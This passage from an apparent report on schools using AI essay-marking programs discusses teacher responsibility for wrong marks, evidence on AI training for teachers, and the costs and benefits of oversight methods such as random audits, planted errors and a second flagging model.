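- If the essay was one of the 114 that the teacher had no time to read, the school is mostly responsible, because it assigned a check that nobody could have completed. On the account that Sterz and colleagues give, the teacher lacked the knowledge needed to be morally responsible for the error.
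- If the maker knew that its program gives strong essays low marks and didn't tell the school, the maker shares the responsibility.
- If the teacher read the essay, saw that 9 was too low and left the mark alone, the teacher is responsible for failing to correct it.

These are moral judgements, and a court or an employer might divide the responsibility differently.

The teacher shouldn't present marks for unread essays as checked, even if there isn't time to read them all. Approving the whole list hides the problem from students and the school, which may conclude that three hours were enough. A program could make honesty easier by letting teachers label marks "not reviewed". The school would then have to decide whether to send out 114 unchecked marks or pay for another nine and a half hours of reading.

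The AI Act would give this teacher little say in the purchase. Article 26 requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before making workers "subject to" a high-risk system, but it does not give them a right to refuse. The requirement may not cover a teacher who uses the program only on students' essays.

Training the teacher to use the program is a good defence for the school only if it helps teachers catch wrong marks, and it doesn't make up for the missing hours.

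## Training and tools meant to improve checking

Most American teachers have now had some training on AI, but little of it seems to cover how to catch AI's mistakes. The share with any training rose from 13% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 50% in fall 2025 (Education Week, 2025). It reached 58% last winter, including 22% who had attended several sessions and 9% whose training was ongoing (Heubeck, *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, 2026). *AI Early Adopters* (Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure, with 55% of teachers trained by a school or district, but only 2% of teachers called their training substantial.

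Schools often start AI training with ways to save time. Anthony Salutari, a high school principal in Connecticut, told Heubeck that his team first showed teachers how to use AI for planning lessons, scheduling and emailing parents. He found it harder to get beyond AI as an "efficiency tool". MeriTalk SLG reported that district leaders interviewed for a RAND survey said their early sessions aimed to reduce fear of the technology. Such sessions may persuade more teachers to use a marking program, but they don't teach them how to recognize which of its marks to doubt.

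Teachers differ in their access to training and their interest in it. Dusseault and colleagues report that 87% of high-income districts provide training, compared with 62% of low-income ones. In a survey of 651 teachers early this year, 37% were only slightly or not at all eager to learn more about using AI in their teaching. New teachers may arrive better prepared, since most teacher education programmes now offer some instruction on AI, according to Klein's *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (2026).

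### A union academy paid for by AI companies

The largest American effort comes from a teachers' union, the American Federation of Teachers. Its National Academy for AI Instruction plans to give free workshops and online courses to 400,000 teachers, about one in ten, by 2030, K-12 Dive reported. The academy held its first training session in New York on 18 March 2026, according to Education Week.

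Microsoft is providing $12.5 million of the National Academy for AI Instruction's $23 million budget, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to Particle.news' *Teachers’ Union and Tech Giants Launch $23 Million AI Academy*. The union says it wants to put teachers "in the driver's seat", THE Journal's *New National Academy for AI Instruction to Provide Free AI Training* (2025) reported. Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025) raises the worry that a company that earns money when teachers use AI has little reason to teach them when not to use it. However, such a company also knows more than anyone about how its models fail.

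The budget comes to about $58 per teacher, enough for an online course but not for many hours of individual feedback. The academy doesn't seem to have published any test of whether its graduates catch more errors than other teachers.

### A short lesson made students more suspicious

Teaching people how AI works and where it fails does not reliably help them catch its errors. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other text, a full lesson, also explained how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full lesson and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

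Each student then tried eight mathematics puzzles meant for seventh- and eighth-graders. ChatGPT's answer appeared below each puzzle and was right for four of the eight. Students could accept the answer, or reject it and choose from four others.

| | Full lesson (19 students) | Control text (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
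| Sound decisions to accept or reject, out of eight | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The lesson did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong answers, but it significantly increased how often they rejected correct ones. It seems to have made them warier of ChatGPT without helping them tell its good answers from its bad ones. The trial had only 36 students, so a useful benefit remains possible. A rough 95% interval for the effect on wrong answers runs from 27 percentage points fewer accepted to 13 more. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments, with other kinds of AI, in which a short text reduced over-reliance.

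Rejecting a wrong answer was also much easier than correcting it. Students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but then chose the right answer only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A history teacher covering physics could similarly suspect that a mark is wrong without knowing what it should be.

Telling people to be sceptical has worked no better. In two German experiments, people sorted geometric shapes with advice from an AI that got worse during the task. TRR 318, a German research centre, reported that urging them to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

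### Practice on real answers looks more promising

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer, two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Students learned why chatbots fail, then practiced judging a chatbot's answers in small groups. Each group predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

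Two days later, these students and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Half of the prompts suggested to them left out information the chatbot needed. Workshop students accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. After accepting one, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher.

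The workshop may be only partly responsible for the better results, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended. The analysis also left out 46 of the 162 students, including 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test. The students did not practise checking facts against an outside source, which is a large part of what teachers have to do.

A similar course for teachers could use real scripts from their own subject. Teachers would check twenty AI marks, some of them wrong, and find out after each one whether they had judged it correctly. This kind of feedback helped Czech speakers learn to recognize AI-written texts. The set would also need plenty of correct marks, or teachers might learn to reject everything. No published trial seems to have tested such a course with teachers.

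### Trials with teachers, but no results on oversight yet

Studies of AI training for teachers have mostly not measured whether it improves their checking of AI output. Lademann, Henze and colleagues (2025) surveyed German teachers before and after an online course, with 291 answering questions on AI literacy and 436 on attitudes. Such a survey can't show whether teachers catch more wrong marks, and a before-and-after comparison can't show how they would have changed without the course. In Lima, the World Bank's *AI in the Classroom* is testing whether training primary teachers to use large language models improves teaching and learning. That trial was due to end this month.

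*Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), by the team behind the Greek marking experiment, sets out a much more direct test. Its eight-week course has places for 600 teachers, while another 600 wait for a later round. Everyone on the course spends five weeks learning to use AI. For the last three weeks, a random half learn to oversee it by looking for errors and bias, cross-checking sources and deciding when to rely on their own judgement. The other half learn about digital tools without AI, such as online quizzes. If the oversight group then checks better than the other group, the oversight lessons should be the reason, since both groups train for the same length of time.

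The researchers planned to test the teachers with AI marks of varying strictness before the course, after week five and at the end. The registration doesn't specify how many of those marks would be correct. Without some correct ones, the test couldn't distinguish better judgement from the general suspicion that Puppart and Aru found. Testing also ends with the course, so it can't show whether the habit lasts into the next school year.

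The trial was due to finish in June 2026, but no results seem to have appeared. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School in August that telling people AI can be wrong was not enough, and that training should show them "how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". The team's published paper also recommends training in error patterns, according to EducationHQ, but the paper's experiment did not include any training.

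A second trial in the same programme may help schools decide which teachers should learn together. *Does Shared Expertise Improve Learning?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a plan to put 750 teachers into groups of five, either from the same field or from different ones, and then measure how well they oversee AI. A physics teacher might show a history teacher which errors to look for, or explain them in terms the history teacher can't follow. This trial was due to end in July and has no posted results either.

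### What each change to the task would cost

Training is meant to help teachers check the same list of marks more carefully. Schools and software companies can also change how the list works. The table shows roughly how much more time each option takes than approving the AI's marks unread, for 100 essays that take five minutes each to mark.

| Change | Extra time for 100 essays | Evidence from teachers |
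|---|---|---|
| Marking every essay before seeing the AI's mark | 8 hours 20 minutes | Small studies used this order but did not test it against others |
| A 15-second pause before each AI mark appears | 25 minutes | Apparently none |
| The rubric shown beside each mark | Little, unless the teacher rereads the essay | A registered trial without results |
| A written reason for each mark | At least 7 minutes | An experiment with tutors, on short answers |
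| A random audit of ten essays | 50 minutes | Apparently none |
| Planted errors | A few minutes, plus whatever checking the teacher does | A registered trial without results |
| A second AI that flags 16 essays | 1 hour 20 minutes | Apparently none |

### Judging before the AI does

A teacher who marks an essay before seeing the AI's mark has their own judgement to compare with it, but the AI's mark can still influence the final mark. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists made their own estimates, saw the AI's figures and then moved on average about halfway towards them. They moved further under time pressure. If a teacher gave an essay 14 out of 20 and the AI gave it 10, the same halfway shift would bring the teacher's mark to about 12.

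Moving halfway makes the mark more accurate if the essay deserved a 10, but less accurate if it deserved a 14. The school could therefore ask teachers to change a mark only for a reason they can point to in the essay, and to send large disagreements to a colleague. Teachers who mark first lose the time the AI would have saved them, so this approach makes most sense for a final exam, where the AI would act as a second marker.

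A quicker version makes the teacher pause briefly, or commit to a rough judgement such as "top half of the class", before the AI's mark appears. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing. According to Farooq and colleagues, *To trust or to think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) showed that they reduce over-reliance but leave users less satisfied. That experiment did not involve teachers marking work. If the software lets teachers switch the pause off, many probably will.

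Slowing down may also introduce errors. The Estonian students who took longer to decide accepted fewer of ChatGPT's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. This was only a correlation, since nobody made them slow down. A 15-second pause is also too short for rereading an essay, though it is long enough for a two-sentence answer.

### Rubrics and reasons

Farooq and colleagues propose that AI tools prompt teachers for the relevant standard before producing anything, then show it beside the output. Teachers would no longer have to look for the rubric, and could see which line each mark depends on. They also want schools to set aside time for teachers to compare the output with the standard. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, and teachers given a checklist in the Greek experiment still did not correct the marks fully.

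Explaining an AI's mark can make tutors more likely to accept it, whether or not it is right. In *AI Knows Best?*, the AI was right on 16 of every 20 questions. Adding a paragraph of reasoning to its verdict raised the tutors' error rate on the questions the AI got wrong from 66% to 75%. It also made them less likely to reject correct verdicts, so their overall accuracy rose only from 70% to 73%, while their time per question rose from about 6 seconds to 10. Highlighting the relevant words took tutors just as long and didn't significantly improve their accuracy either.

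A tutor who had simply accepted every verdict would have scored 80%. The tutors' overrides therefore did more harm than good on average.

A reason is more useful if the teacher can check it quickly. A teacher can confirm "the second paragraph gives no evidence" in a few seconds, but checking "the argument lacks depth" means judging the whole essay again. In the trial that Goulas and colleagues registered in 2025, some teachers see the rubric context and a one-sentence reason together, so researchers won't be able to tell from the results which of the two helps.

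### Random audits

In a random audit, the teacher fully marks a few essays without looking at the AI's marks, then compares the two. Suppose the teacher audits 10 of 100 essays and the AI gets 10% of marks badly wrong. The chance that all ten audited marks are sound is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the teacher has a 65% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% of marks are wrong, that chance falls to about 10%.

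| Share of marks that are wrong | Chance that auditing ten essays finds an error | Essays needed for a 95% chance | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 5% | 40% | 59 | 4 hours 55 minutes |
| 1% | 10% | 299 | About 25 hours |

Finding no errors in ten essays is therefore weak reassurance, because the true error rate could still be as high as 26%. The teacher also corrects marks only on the essays they read, so if ten of the 100 marks are wrong, nine will remain wrong on average. The audit is mainly useful as a warning that the teacher should mark the rest or stop using the program.

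Schools are much more likely to find errors if they combine teachers' audits. If twenty teachers each audit ten essays marked by the same program, the combined sample of 200 gives them an 87% chance of finding at least one error, even when only 1% of marks are wrong. Someone then has to collect the results and act even if only one mark is wrong.

### Planted errors

The program could also change a few marks on purpose. Once the teacher had approved the list, the program would show which changes they had missed and restore the original marks before students saw any. Teachers would regularly have errors to find, even if the program were accurate, and would learn straight away how well they were checking.

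Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real ones get through. Suppose a program plants 30 wrong marks over a term and the teacher corrects 20 of them, or two thirds. If the teacher also corrects eight real errors, there were probably about 12 in total, and about four reached students. The estimate is good only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Almost any teacher would notice a 0 on an excellent essay, so planting errors that obvious would make the estimate of missed errors too low.

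The trial by Goulas and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because some of its AI marks are deliberately wrong. But the registration doesn't mention telling teachers which errors they missed, so the trial would measure their checking rather than train it. A school that plants errors should tell its teachers beforehand and use the results to improve the check. If it used the results to discipline teachers, they would have a reason to change any mark that looked slightly odd.

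### A second AI that flags doubtful marks

A second AI can mark the same essays independently and flag any whose marks differ. The teacher then spends the available time checking the essays most likely to be marked wrongly. Suppose ten of 100 marks are wrong, and the second AI flags seven of those along with nine of the 90 correct ones. Reading the 16 flagged essays at five minutes each takes an hour and 20 minutes, and a careful teacher could correct most of the errors.

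However, different models can make the same mistake, as they did in the British study of university assignments. If both AIs give an excellent essay the same mediocre mark, the system has no disagreement to flag. A more cautious system would catch more errors but could use up most of the time saved, as the filter did in the calculus exam at ETH Zürich.

A missing flag can also make a teacher less careful with the other 84 essays, three of which have wrong marks in this example. The teacher could audit ten of them at random, but this would take another 50 minutes and have only about a one in three chance of finding at least one of the three. Texas similarly combines flags with a random sample.
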